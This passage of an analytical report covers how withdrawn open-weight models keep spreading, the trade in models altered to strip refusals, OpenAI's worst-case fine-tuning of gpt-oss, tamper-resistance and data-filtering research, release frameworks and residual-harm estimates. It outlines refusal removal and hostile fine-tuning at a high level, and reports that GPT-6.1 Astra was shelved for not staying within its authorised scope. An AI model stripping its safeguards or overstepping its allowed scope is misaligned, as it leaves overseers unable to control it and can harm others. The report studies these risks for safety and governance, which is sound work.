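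4. Others build on it. They fine-tune the model or merge it with another one, and publish the result under a new name with most of the original's abilities.
5. Software makers add the model to their tools. A user can then install it with one command and may never learn that the publisher withdrew it.

WizardLM-2 passed through the first three stages quickly. In a Hugging Face discussion titled *winner winner chicken dinner*, one user mentioned downloading the model before its removal, and others were already running heavily compressed versions and praising its coding.

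Compression and fine-tuning also make copies harder to find. A platform can search for files identical to the original, but both processes change the weights and therefore the file, so the search would miss these copies. The platform then has to rely on the name and description the uploader chose.

The licence keeps much of this copying legal. Apache 2.0 describes its copyright permission as perpetual and irrevocable, as long as the user follows its terms. A publisher can stop distributing the model or release the next version under a stricter licence, but cannot withdraw the permission from people who already have a copy. Those people can also share copies under the same terms.

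Microsoft released VibeVoice under the MIT licence, which is also permissive. Unlike Apache 2.0, it does not contain the word "irrevocable", though people who share software generally treat it as irrevocable. AEmotion Studio states that the licence "remains in force on the released weights". The person who re-uploaded the larger model as *VibeVoice 7B* was less certain and invited any rights holder who disagreed to file a copyright complaint with Hugging Face. Copies were still online in August 2026, so either Microsoft did not complain about them or its complaints failed.

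Microsoft's documentation describes VibeVoice as not "licensed" for impersonation or disinformation, but the MIT licence itself contains no limits on use. Even if a court enforced the documentation's limits, nobody would have to delete the model. Using a cloned voice to commit fraud is illegal whatever the licence permits.

### The trade in altered models

The best figures on redistribution concern models altered to remove their trained refusals. For *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), the security firm 10a Labs searched Hugging Face for such models published between January 2024 and early March 2026. It used 55 search terms, some in Chinese and Japanese, and reviewed everything that 15 prolific accounts had published.

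The search produced 17,727 candidate entries. OpenAI's GPT-5 sorted them in a single pass and rejected about 30% as irrelevant. The rest included 3,471 original altered models and 8,164 compressed redistributions, an average of about 2.4 per original. Three accounts were responsible for 52% of the redistributions, and the largest alone for 36%.

No human checked a sample of GPT-5's decisions, and 10a Labs did not measure how many relevant models GPT-5 missed or how many irrelevant ones it included. The totals are therefore rough. They also count entries on the site, several of which can contain the same weights. The concentration in three accounts is probably more reliable, because their lead is too large for scattered sorting errors to explain.

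Most of the original altered models came from a different group of people than the redistributors. 10a Labs counted at least 1,055 accounts that altered models and at least 1,011 that redistributed them. Only 24% of the accounts that altered models also redistributed them, and 61% had published only one altered model. A person who alters a model therefore doesn't need to publicise or compress it, because strangers will do that. The largest redistributor takes requests from the public.

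10a Labs concludes that removing an original does not "meaningfully reduce availability". Its strongest example is the second-largest redistributor, whose profile and models disappeared from Hugging Face after 10a Labs had collected its data. The account had published 936 compressed versions. 10a Labs reports that copies persist elsewhere but does not say how many versions survived. Most of these altered models come from families whose publishers still offer the originals, so the study shows how redistribution works but is weaker evidence of what happens after a publisher withdraws a model.

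### What hosting platforms can still do

Hugging Face and similar sites can't delete files on people's computers, but they decide what other people can find and install. They can remove copies after a complaint from the rights holder, close an account, or refuse to host a model that people often use for abuse. Thiel also criticised Civitai, a platform popular with people who make AI pornography, for lacking measures to stop users from making images of children. A platform could require such measures before it hosts an image generator, whether or not the publisher has withdrawn it.

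The 10a Labs figures suggest starting with the redistributors, since acting against a few large accounts would affect far more copies than removing originals one by one. This would probably work for a while, but someone else could set up the partly automated conversion that the largest accounts depend on. Closing accounts would also affect legitimate users. Altered models make up only 6% of what the third-largest redistributor publishes, so closing that account would remove more than 24,000 other models. Removing the altered models individually would avoid this but take much more work.

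Companies that run open models for customers have better control. Featherless could end its customers' access to WizardLM-2 as easily as a developer can switch off its own hosted model, though customers could still download and run the weights themselves. In August 2026 none of the hosting companies connected to Hugging Face was running Bezzam's version of VibeVoice-Large, so people who wanted to use it had to own or rent a suitable computer.

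### Whether removal still reduces casual use

Most people who want a model take whatever is easiest to install, so removing the official copy may prevent a lot of use even if the model remains available elsewhere. 10a Labs found some support for this in 1,643 applications on GitHub that used or recommended altered models. The instructions for 43% of the applications mentioned Ollama, a program that installs a model with a single command, while 14% mentioned downloading directly from Hugging Face. One family of models appeared in 30% of the applications, mainly because Ollama offered it by default.

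The timing supports the same explanation. The number of new applications began to rise faster in mid-2025 as Ollama matured, several months before a new tool greatly increased the supply of altered models. This could be a coincidence, and developers who publish applications on GitHub are not typical users. But if even they prefer the convenient option, people with less technical skill probably prefer it more strongly.

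Downloads of the withdrawn models are harder to interpret. *VibeVoice*, a copy of a copy of VibeVoice-Large, had only three downloads in the month before August 2026. Many surviving copies may be almost unused, but many people could still be using the model through a better-known copy. The 9,808 monthly downloads of WizardLM-2 don't show what the removal achieved either, because nobody knows how many there would have been if Microsoft had left it online, and by 2026 most users had newer models to choose from.

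Withdrawing a model can also draw attention to it. OctoAI reported that interest in WizardLM-2 surged when Microsoft withdrew it, because Reddit users assumed the model was toxic and wanted to try it. OctoAI was trying to sell access to the model, but the number of mirrors makes its account believable.

Taking down a model's official page helps most against impulsive misuse. Many people who used Grok to undress strangers in images probably did so because the function was easy to reach, and few of them would assemble a voice model from backups to do something similar. A criminal planning a telephone scam might well assemble one. The protection against impulsive misuse lasts until somebody repackages the model as conveniently as Bezzam did with VibeVoice-Large.

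## gpt-oss and GPT-6.1 Astra: deciding before release

Microsoft withdrew WizardLM-2 and VibeVoice when other people already had the weights. OpenAI made two release decisions while it still controlled the models. On 5 August 2025, it published the weights of gpt-oss, a pair of language models, after training the larger one to be as dangerous as possible and testing the result. It can't take those weights back. In September 2026, it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a hosted model it had planned to release in October, though it could still release it.

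### OpenAI's reasons

The larger gpt-oss model fits on a single 80 GB graphics chip, and the smaller one can run with as little as 16 GB of memory, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). OpenAI released both under the Apache 2.0 licence so developers could adapt them. It hoped they would be especially useful in global health, where privacy and cost can rule out other models.

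OpenAI acknowledged that after publishing the gpt-oss models it could neither add safeguards nor revoke access. It released them because its tests suggested that even a skilled attacker could not turn the larger model into a severe biological or cyber threat, and that open models with similar abilities in biology already existed. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, contrast this release with GPT-4o, where OpenAI could roll back a faulty update. When they wrote, people were downloading the larger gpt-oss model more than 3 million times a month.

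According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. The model was to follow OpenAI's flagship, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI reportedly plans to build successors on the same base, meaning the underlying model before the later training that shapes how it behaves. If the report is right, OpenAI withheld one version and kept most of the capability for later use. Better training on the same base might correct the fault, but a successor could also inherit it.

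OpenAI saw GPT-6.1 Astra fail, but its evidence on gpt-oss was only that it had not managed to make the model dangerous enough to cross a threshold. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, cites the machine learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. By that standard, OpenAI had firmer grounds for its decision about Astra, which it could reverse, than for its release of gpt-oss, which it could not.

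A company can usually take more risks with a hosted model, because it can switch the model off. That option helps less when the model itself oversteps its limits. The model might damage somebody's systems before its provider notices, and switching it off would not repair them.

### How OpenAI looked for the worst case

Before gpt-oss, developers of open-weight models mostly reported how often a model refused unsafe requests. Those refusal rates describe the published version, but anyone can alter the model afterwards. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI instead built altered versions of gpt-oss itself and kept them private.

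The researchers imagined an attacker with strong technical skills, specialised data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. This attacker could train an existing model much further but could not build one like gpt-oss from scratch. Playing that role, OpenAI worked only on the larger model:

1. It trained away the model's refusals until the model refused almost no unsafe requests, while its general abilities stayed intact.
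2. It trained one version further on biology, with a web browser, because browsing had improved earlier models' scores in that field.
3. It trained another version on 264 exercises from hacking competitions, and kept the professional-level exercises for testing.
4. It compared these versions with its own hosted model o3, and the biology version also with three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

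OpenAI left out a third danger it tracks, AI that improves itself, because it judged gpt-oss far from a dangerous level there and thought a little more training was unlikely to change that.

| Test | How the altered gpt-oss performed |
|---|---|
| Long written questions about biological threats | Above the expert baseline of about 20%, and level with the other open models within the margin of error |
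| Practical biology knowledge that is hard to look up | One point above o3 and about level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published laboratory protocols | Below o3 and below the median expert's 42%, but slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| Finding errors in unpublished laboratory protocols | Below o3, but clearly above the other open models |
| Four biology tests run with the non-profit SecureBio | About level with o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 with browsing |
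| Professional hacking-competition exercises | Below o3, and not clearly better than before the extra training |
| Simulated computer networks | 0% without hints, like every other model tested |

The model improved in biology partly because it stopped refusing and partly because it became more capable. According to Zhang, the best models of the time came within five points of OpenAI's estimate of expert performance on the test of practical knowledge. The model remained worse at finding mistakes in laboratory work, even after training aimed at that task.

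The hacking version hardly improved, because the original model had never refused these exercises and browsing produced useful information only 4% of the time. Most failures came from general weaknesses such as managing time badly and giving up too early. Wallace and colleagues estimate that the model would need 367 attempts per exercise to solve 75% of the professional set. A well-funded attacker could afford that many attempts in private, but they would probably attract attention on somebody else's live system.

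### The decision rule and its weak points

OpenAI based its decision on whether an attacker could fine-tune gpt-oss to the "High" level in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity, and whether releasing it would significantly advance what open models can do in biology. A model reaches High in biology if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get otherwise, in creating known biological threats. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed tests of a fine-tuned version and concluded that it did not reach High in either field.

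The first question is about an absolute limit and the second is about marginal risk. It makes sense to ask both, because a model could be very dangerous and still add little to what others have already published. But OpenAI did not commit to a score above which it would have withheld the weights. Wallace and colleagues write that their results contributed to the decision, along with considerations such as the likely threats and available safeguards.

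OpenAI also had less room for error in biology than in cybersecurity. It had judged o3 to be below High, which made o3 a useful comparison, but less than three weeks before the release it had begun treating ChatGPT Agent as High in biology. The altered gpt-oss scored about the same as o3 on SecureBio's tests, so it may also have been close to the threshold.

The answer to the second question depends on which version of gpt-oss one compares with other open models. OpenAI writes in the introduction to its model card that an existing open model came close to the altered version on most tests. Wallace and colleagues make that claim only about the unaltered model without browsing, and they found that the altered version was generally the most capable open model. They still judged the added risk to be small. The comparison probably overstates that risk, because they did not fine-tune the rival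 models, and an attacker who did might have raised those scores too.

OpenAI asked SecureBio, the testing organisation METR and the researcher Daniel Kang to review its methods. They made 22 recommendations and labelled 12 of them highly urgent. OpenAI acted on 11 in total, including nine of the urgent ones. In response to the reviewers, it:

- added training data on correcting laboratory protocols, and a new test whose answers were not online
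- replaced an outdated virology test
- tried stronger tools for getting the most out of the model
- explained its assumptions about attackers with few resources and about what fine-tuning would cost them.

These changes addressed real weaknesses. For example, if the model had already seen the answers to a test, its score would be a poor measure of its ability. But the reviewers commented on a draft and heard from the researchers in a one-hour session, which is a much weaker check than repeating the experiments.

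Wallace and colleagues accept that a real attacker might do better than they did. Their training sets were fairly small, their tools were simple, and they did not try training the model on the hazardous documents that OpenAI had left out of its original training. Most of their tests also used harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks. Even so, Casper and colleagues know of no other leading open-weight model whose developer reported such tests before release.

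### Safeguards meant to survive release

OpenAI's assessment measured what an attacker could turn gpt-oss into. Another approach is to build a model that resists tampering. Researchers have tried training a finished model to resist it, and keeping hazardous material out of the training data. They usually measure resistance by how many steps of hostile fine-tuning the model withstands.

| Approach | Hostile training withstood | Cost to other abilities | Known failures |
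|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training and unlearning | Dozens of steps | Depends on the method | The unwanted behaviour returns quickly |
| Training meant to resist tampering | Several hundred steps | Often a serious loss of knowledge and fluency | Even harmless fine-tuning can undo some methods |
| Filtering the training data | Up to 10,000 steps | None observed in general tests | The model can still use hazardous information supplied to it |

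The figure for tamper-resistant training comes from independent tests. Inventors of a method often report that it withstands thousands or tens of thousands of hostile examples, but Casper and colleagues found that independent testers had not confirmed resistance beyond several hundred steps. These testers try settings the inventors did not prepare for, so their results better indicate how the methods would perform after public release.

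Data filtering worked much better in *Deep Ignorance*, a 2025 study by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues. They trained several language models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data with most of the text about biological threats removed. A program first searched every document for suspicious terms. The simpler version of the filter removed any document with at least two such terms. In the more careful version, a small language model checked the suspicious documents from the last phase of training and kept those it classified as harmless. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

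The simpler filter removed 8.4% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.4% in the last phase. Many of these were harmless, but the filtered models did no worse than the unfiltered one on tests of general knowledge and common sense. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on about 300 million tokens, or fragments of words, of the kind of text they had filtered out. The filtered models learned the subject far more slowly than models protected only after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text did not undo the effect of filtering, but it quickly undid the effect of circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a finished model's processing of harmful subjects.

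The longest tests, at ten thousand steps, took about 17 hours on two powerful chips, so computing costs would not deter a determined attacker. The researchers expect good training data to be the greater obstacle, since the harmless substitute data they used, along with its tests, cost more than $200,000 to make. It is still unclear how much real hazardous data an attacker would need.

*Deep Ignorance* also documents several failures:

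- A filtered model answered well when the researchers gave it a document containing the answer. Circuit breaking reduced this problem, but no combination of defences withstood both extra training and supplied documents.
- Adding false documents about the subject to the training data did not help, and often increased the model's measured knowledge.
- Filtering seems to work for specialised knowledge but not for tendencies such as writing abusive text.

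The models had only 6.9 billion parameters (weights), compared with 117 billion in the larger gpt-oss. The researchers did not train them to compete with other models of their size. The tests used questions about harmless related knowledge, not real attempts to cause harm. A larger model might infer more from the documents that pass the filter.

OpenAI filtered hazardous material from gpt-oss's training data and also roughly halved the amount of data from several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a hosted model trained without that reduction, and found no effect from the reduction. This is consistent with *Deep Ignorance*, because a model can probably learn most of a subject from half the documents about it. But it means that a developer's statement that it filtered its data is worth little without details of what it removed and a test of the result.

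Later work has refined the method but left these problems largely unsolved. Casper and colleagues reviewed the studies published since and concluded that filtering works better for whole fields of science or engineering than for narrow topics. This is a problem for a developer who wants a model that is good at biology but without knowledge of a few dangerous procedures. Cybersecurity may be harder still, because defenders and attackers need much of the same knowledge. Other researchers have tried confining selected abilities to separate modules that the developer can leave out of the published version, but so far only in small models.

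### The dispute over open release

Supporters of open release argue from marginal risk, saying that keeping a new model's weights secret protects nobody if the model does only what people can already do easily with other tools. They also point to benefits that hosted models can't fully provide. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) lists many of them. Outside researchers can check a developer's claims and study how the model works internally, hospitals can keep sensitive data on their own machines, and speakers of less common languages can adapt a model that wasn't designed for them.

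Open weights also make users less dependent on a few companies and governments. People who run a model themselves can't lose access to it the way Claude Fable 5's customers did. Criminals who run a model themselves are protected in the same way, so the two sides can agree on the facts and still disagree about release.

Opponents stress that publication is irreversible and that the stakes are growing. Casper and colleagues estimate that leading open-weight models are about 6 to 12 months behind the best hosted ones, and Zhang notes that DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, released in December 2025, beat OpenAI's GPT-5 on many well-known reasoning tests. Some companies already say they cannot rule out dangerous abilities in their hosted models. If the gap stays the same, open models will have any such abilities within about a year.

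One disagreement is about what to compare a new model with. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with a version of o3 without refusals, to estimate what attackers could get from o3 by circumventing its safeguards. But OpenAI can repair those safeguards or withdraw o3, while attackers will keep other open models whatever anyone does. Comparing gpt-oss with those open models is therefore a better measure of its marginal risk.

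Assessing only marginal risk can also mislead when many developers do it in turn. Suppose each new open model scores two points higher than the last on a test of dangerous knowledge. Each developer can truthfully claim to have added little, but after ten releases the best open model scores 20 points higher. Wallace and colleagues recognise this problem and recommend also considering absolute risk, as OpenAI did with its High threshold.

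The two sides also disagree about whether open models help attackers or defenders more in cybersecurity. Tse and colleagues argue that defenders can respond faster because they can inspect a model, adapt it and run it on their own systems. Zhang is more pessimistic because defenders have to guard against every exploit, while an attacker needs only one to succeed, and defenders can't yet trust AI tools enough to use them in their most sensitive systems. He cites an early poll in which experts leaned towards thinking attackers would have the advantage, at least in the short term.

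If attackers do gain first, even a few months' delay helps, because defenders can use hosted models to repair their systems in the meantime. One company's delay achieves less if a competitor publishes an equally capable model the next month. The marginal-risk argument is therefore strong for a model that only catches up with existing open models, but weak for one that would be clearly ahead of them.

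### What waiting is worth

Economists use the term option value for what a person gains by keeping a choice open. A developer that holds back a model's weights can still publish them later, but it can't take them back once they are published. But while the developer waits, people go without a useful model.

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 90% chance that a model is safe to publish and a 10% chance that it is dangerous. Publishing a safe model brings a benefit of 100, and publishing a dangerous one does a harm of 500. Waiting six months reduces the benefit to 90. The last column shows the sum of the two results, each multiplied by its probability.

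| Choice | If the model is safe | If it is dangerous | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish now | 100 | −500 | 40 |
| Wait, find out which it is, and publish only if it is safe | 90 | 0 | 81 |
| Wait, learn nothing, and publish | 90 | −500 | 31 |

Publishing now looks acceptable on its own because the average result is positive. Waiting is much better if the developer will learn the truth, because the developer then gives up 10 in the likely case to avoid losing 500 in the unlikely one, but it only adds delay if the developer will learn nothing.

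In this example, waiting is worthwhile even with imperfect tests, as long as they catch more than 18% of dangerous models and raise no false alarms. A developer who has run out of useful tests has less reason to wait, but can also learn by watching how people misuse similar models.

If the developer could take back a dangerous model after harm worth only 20, publishing now would bring an average of 88, which is better than waiting. This is why a provider can reasonably release a hosted model with less certainty than it would need to publish weights, as long as it can stop the harm in time. OpenAI may have doubted that it could do so with GPT-6.1 Astra.

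Substitutes matter for the same reason. If an equally dangerous open model already exists, publishing another might add harm worth 50 instead of 500. Publishing now would then bring an average of 85, slightly more than waiting. OpenAI's case for releasing gpt-oss resembles this version of the example. Developers don't know any of these numbers well, and severe harm is the hardest to estimate, but the example shows which facts the decision depends on.

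### Staged release

A developer can also widen access gradually and learn from each stage. OpenAI did this in 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared people would use the model to mass-produce misleading text. It published a small version in February, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November.

Seven years later, the Chinese company Z.AI took a similar approach with GLM-5.3. According to Tse and colleagues, the company cited risks of misuse and first let selected security partners evaluate the model under controlled conditions. It then widened access, including through an API, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations and other preparations. Z.AI employees helped write this account, so it is the company's own description of what it did. It doesn't show whether the early stages found anything or could have stopped the release.

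OpenAI published the weights of progressively larger models in stages. Each stage was irreversible, but a mistake at an early stage would have released only a weak model. Z.AI kept control of its model's weights until the final stage and could have withdrawn the model at any point before then. Z.AI's method leaves the developer more choices, but people who want to study the weights or run the model privately have to wait longer.

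Casper and colleagues discuss technical ways of stopping partway between hosted and open:

- In a split deployment, users run part of the model on their own machines and the developer keeps the rest on its servers. The developer can end access, but the exchange of data slows the model down, and users may manage to reconstruct the missing part.
- A hardware lock lets a model run only on approved, secure machines. Smaller developers may find such machines too expensive.
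- With some forms of encryption, users hold a model that they can't use without the developer's help. Existing systems can handle models with tens of millions of parameters, while the larger gpt-oss has about 117 billion.

Staging helps only if the developer is willing to stop. A company that has already announced when it will publish the weights will find it harder to stop if problems emerge in the last week. Selected partners also behave differently from the public. They may find technical faults, but few of them will misuse the model, and nobody can observe private misuse of the weights before they are published.

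### The 2026 framework for open weights

Concordia AI, which works on AI safety and governance, wrote the framework with Z.AI (Tse et al., 2026). Most rules for managing AI risk are written for developers who can monitor users, restrict access or reverse a release. The framework adapts those rules for developers who will lose these powers. Z.AI has a commercial interest in open release remaining possible.

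Tse and colleagues ask developers to weigh four things: where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it can do after hostile fine-tuning, and how well society could withstand the resulting harm. A release becomes unacceptable when the first three together exceed what society can absorb. Because the same weights reach careless amateurs and well-funded attackers alike, a given ability should count as dangerous at a lower level in an open model than in a hosted one. The developer then places the model in one of three zones:

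| Zone | What the developer should do |
|---|---|
| Green: the risk is broadly acceptable, even from altered versions | Publish the weights, with documentation and ways for people to report problems |
| Yellow: the risk is tolerable only with further measures | Use staged release, limit access to approved researchers or users, or offer the model through an API while evaluation continues |
| Red: the model crosses a line such as a severe biological or cyber threat | Suspend the release and evaluate the model again |

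The framework requires developers to run tests like OpenAI's on gpt-oss, which look for the most dangerous version of the model that others could make. It also recommends giving auditors full access to the weights, filtering the training data, and testing again whenever the model or its tools change significantly. Developers should also review the cumulative effect of successive releases, which answers the main objection to relying on marginal risk.

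The framework's main weakness is that it gives no formula for combining the four considerations. Tse and colleagues call for a holistic judgement, so two developers could put the same model in different zones without either breaking a rule. A developer that wants to publish will be tempted to place its model in the green zone. Outside auditors could limit this, but the framework is advisory and gives nobody the power to stop a release.

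The framework offers much less help when a model is found to belong in the red zone only after its weights are public. Tse and colleagues concede that the release "cannot be reversed" and that others must take over the response. Download sites and hosting companies can verify customers' identities and monitor use, researchers can trace altered copies, and developers can warn one another about incidents. But people can remove the marks that identify a model, and copies spread beyond any one site's control, as happened with WizardLM-2 and VibeVoice. The framework also leaves open who is responsible when somebody alters a published model and causes harm with it.

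## How to estimate the risk that remains after a withdrawal

Tse and colleagues wrote their framework for developers who have not yet released a model. A company or regulator that has just withdrawn one needs to estimate how much of the harm will continue. It can continue through copies that people still have, substitutes, and surviving data and derived models. Harm that the product did before the withdrawal can also last for years.

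### Evidence for each channel

| Channel | Evidence that would measure it | How the evidence can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Copies still in use | Downloads, mirrors on hosting sites, apps that include the model, traces of it in reported misuse | One download can serve many users or none, and private copies leave no public trace |
| Substitutes | Data on where users went, and tests of the same harmful task on other products | People who misuse a product seldom answer surveys, and a test score does not measure harm |
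| Data and derived models | Lists of backups, fine-tuned versions and partners who received data | The company usually writes the list itself |
| Harm already done | Complaints, lawsuits, hotline reports, payments to victims | Many victims never complain, or learn the cause years later |

The provider of a hosted model can count harmful requests only while the model is running, so it should save a baseline count before the shutdown. Afterward, it has to look for evidence of harm elsewhere, such as in reports to hotlines and the police. These reports can rise or fall for unrelated reasons, so it helps to compare them with reports of a similar harm that the product did not contribute to.

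### A formula for the remaining share

A simple formula combines copies and substitutes. It is only an illustration, not an established method:

**remaining share of harmful use = k + (1 − k) × s × r**

- k is the share of harmful use that continues on copies.
- s is the share of the rest whose users switch to a substitute.
- r is the substitute's effectiveness, meaning how much harm these users can do with it compared with the withdrawn product. If r is 1, the two are equally effective.

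Suppose half of the users without a copy switch to a substitute that is 60% as effective, so s = 0.5 and r = 0.6. A hosted model leaves no copies, so k = 0 and 30% of the harmful use remains (0.5 × 0.6). If the model is widely copied and k = 0.7, then 70% of the harmful use continues on copies and another 9% on substitutes (0.3 × 0.5 × 0.6), for a total of 79%.

| Effectiveness of the substitute (r) | Remaining share, hosted model (k = 0) | Remaining share, widely copied model (k = 0.7) |
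|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 15% | 74.5% |
| 0.6 | 30% | 79% |
| 0.8 | 40% | 82% |
| 1 | 50% | 85% |

Even when r is 1, withdrawing the hosted model halves the harmful use, because half the users don't look for a substitute. For the widely copied model, the quality of substitutes hardly matters, because most of the harmful use can continue on existing copies.

The value of r can also exceed 1. A person who loses access to a hosted model with good filters may move to an open-weight model with none, and do more harm with it. With s = 0.5 and r = 2, withdrawing the hosted model does not reduce the risk, and with a higher r it increases the risk.

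A single value of s can hide large differences between users. Suppose casual users account for 80% of the harmful uses of a hosted model but only 20% of the harm, and determined criminals account for the rest. If one in ten casual users and nine in ten criminals switch to a substitute, and r = 0.6, then about 16% of the harmful uses remain, but about 44% of the harm. A company that counts only uses would therefore overestimate how much harm the withdrawal had prevented.

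Derived models count towards k if they keep the harmful ability. Surviving data do not count until somebody trains a new model on them. The formula omits harm already done and the publicity that a withdrawal can give a model, as it did for WizardLM-2.

It also leaves out the harm that a withdrawal does to legitimate users. Suppose misuse of a model does 100 units of harm, and legitimate users would lose 40 units if it disappeared. Withdrawing the hosted model in the example prevents 70 units, which justifies the loss, but withdrawing the widely copied one prevents only 21. Legitimate users can also keep copies and find substitutes, which reduces their loss. But their loss may shrink less than the prevented harm does, because a hospital or bank may be more reluctant than a criminal to run a withdrawn model from an unofficial source.

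### How many users switch

Studies of other online services give some idea of s, although none of them involved an AI model. *Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) examined websites that flood other sites with traffic for a fee. When police closed just one of these websites, attacks fell only briefly. An FBI operation in December 2018 combined closures with arrests and reduced attacks by about a third for at least ten weeks. Other such websites stayed open throughout, so the remaining two-thirds includes attacks by customers who never had to switch.

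Reddit closed several hateful forums in 2015. *You Can't Stay Here* (Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan and colleagues, 2017) found that more users of these forums than expected stopped using Reddit. Those who stayed cut their use of hate speech by at least 80%, and the forums they moved to did not become significantly more hateful. But the study covered only Reddit, so it does not show what the people who left did elsewhere.

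In *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?*, Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues (2021) followed two communities that moved from Reddit to their own websites. Both posted less afterwards and attracted fewer newcomers. Members of one, a community of Donald Trump's supporters, also showed more signs of toxicity and radicalisation. A closure can therefore reduce the number of people involved while those who remain become more extreme.

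These results suggest that many casual users give up when a service closes, but they probably understate how many would switch between AI models. A forum is valuable because of its other members, who may not all move to the same place, whereas one person can switch models alone. Paid attack websites are a closer comparison, because their customers also want a tool and can buy it elsewhere.

### How many copies a recall can reach

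Recalls of physical products show how hard it is to reduce k. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2011 that owners had brought in an average of about 65% of recalled cars for repair. The Consumer Product Safety Commission estimated in 2017 that recalls corrected only about 6% of the affected consumer products already in people's homes.

A carmaker can find owners through registration records, and owners have a good reason to accept a free repair. The maker of a cheap appliance seldom knows who bought it, and the buyer may prefer to throw it away or take the risk. The publisher of an open-weight model is in an even weaker position. It usually doesn't know who has the weights, and holders have less reason to cooperate because the danger often falls on other people.

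If a recall of the widely copied model worked as well as a car recall, k would fall from 0.7 to about 0.25, and 47% of the harmful use would remain instead of 79%. If it worked only as well as a consumer product recall, 76% would remain. Both figures are optimistic because they assume that harmful users comply as often as everyone else. People who delete the model can also download it again from a mirror, whereas a returned car stays off the road until somebody repairs it.

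### How good the substitutes are

Estimates of r can vary widely between tests of hacking ability. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Moonshot AI's open-weight model Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for top US models, a ratio of 0.42. The testing company Vals found a much smaller gap on simulated corporate networks. According to the-geek.ru's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей*, an open DeepSeek model completed 73% of the tasks and OpenAI's restricted model Daybreak completed 81%, a ratio of 0.90. The two comparisons used different models and tasks, so neither ratio is a general value for r.

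Average scores also hide thresholds. On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, published results from a simulated company network with strong defences. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the network in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, and the network had no human defenders. For an attacker who wants to take over such a network, a substitute no better than GPT-5.6 Sol would have an r of about zero, even if its average score were close to that of the Astra models.

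For easier attacks, r may already be close to 1. *Open-weight models*, a collection by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, includes an October 2026 report on the open-weight model GLM-5.3. According to the report, the model took security fixes for the Firefox browser that developers had published but users had not yet received, and turned them into working attacks on six releases for roughly $1,000 each. An attacker who needs only attacks like these loses little when a stronger hosted model goes offline.

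A cheap substitute can partly make up for lower quality, because its user can afford more attempts. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), one long attack exercise cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could run DeepSeek about 70 times for the price of one Claude run. The extra runs help only if the model is capable of completing every step.

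Many people also can't run the best open models themselves. Kimi K3's files take up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, lists a configuration of at least 64 specialised chips for running it. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* covers Mozilla's figures. The best open model that fits on a single graphics chip scores 23 points below the top model, and the best that fits on one server scores 10 points below. Most users of a very large open model therefore depend on a hosting company, which can cut them off. A well-funded group can buy or rent its own machines, so r is higher for that group than for an amateur.

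### How long open models take to catch up

The value of r rises as open models improve, so the lag between closed and open models gives a rough estimate of how long a withdrawal helps. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated the average lag at four months, using an index that combines many tests of ability. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open-weight model available and looked for the last date on which the best closed model was not clearly better.

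This method favors open models, because it counts an open model as having caught up if there was at least a 5% chance that it was better. When Epoch AI required a higher score outright, the average lag grew to six months. Epoch AI warns that the gap may be larger still. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, possibly because their developers tune them more heavily for the public ones, and leading companies don't always release their best models.

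AISI measured hacking ability alone and found a lag of 4–7 months, down from 6–10 months through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models released four months earlier. It did less well on simulated networks, where a model has to carry out a long attack without help. In one 32-step exercise, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older.

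AISI regards the result from the networks as weaker evidence because the tests used few networks, none with active defenders. AISI probably underestimated open models slightly because it did not tune its setup for them. It also cautions that its result does not predict whether open models will repeat the sudden jump that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, likewise judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open model for hacking when it came out, but was still significantly behind the strongest closed US models.

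Newer estimates still differ. Mozilla compared the length of the tasks that models can complete. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used Epoch AI's index of hacking ability, and Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) used a general index from the firm Artificial Analysis.

| Estimate | Ability measured | Lag of the best open model |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months, or 6 under a stricter test |
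| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | General | 93 days |

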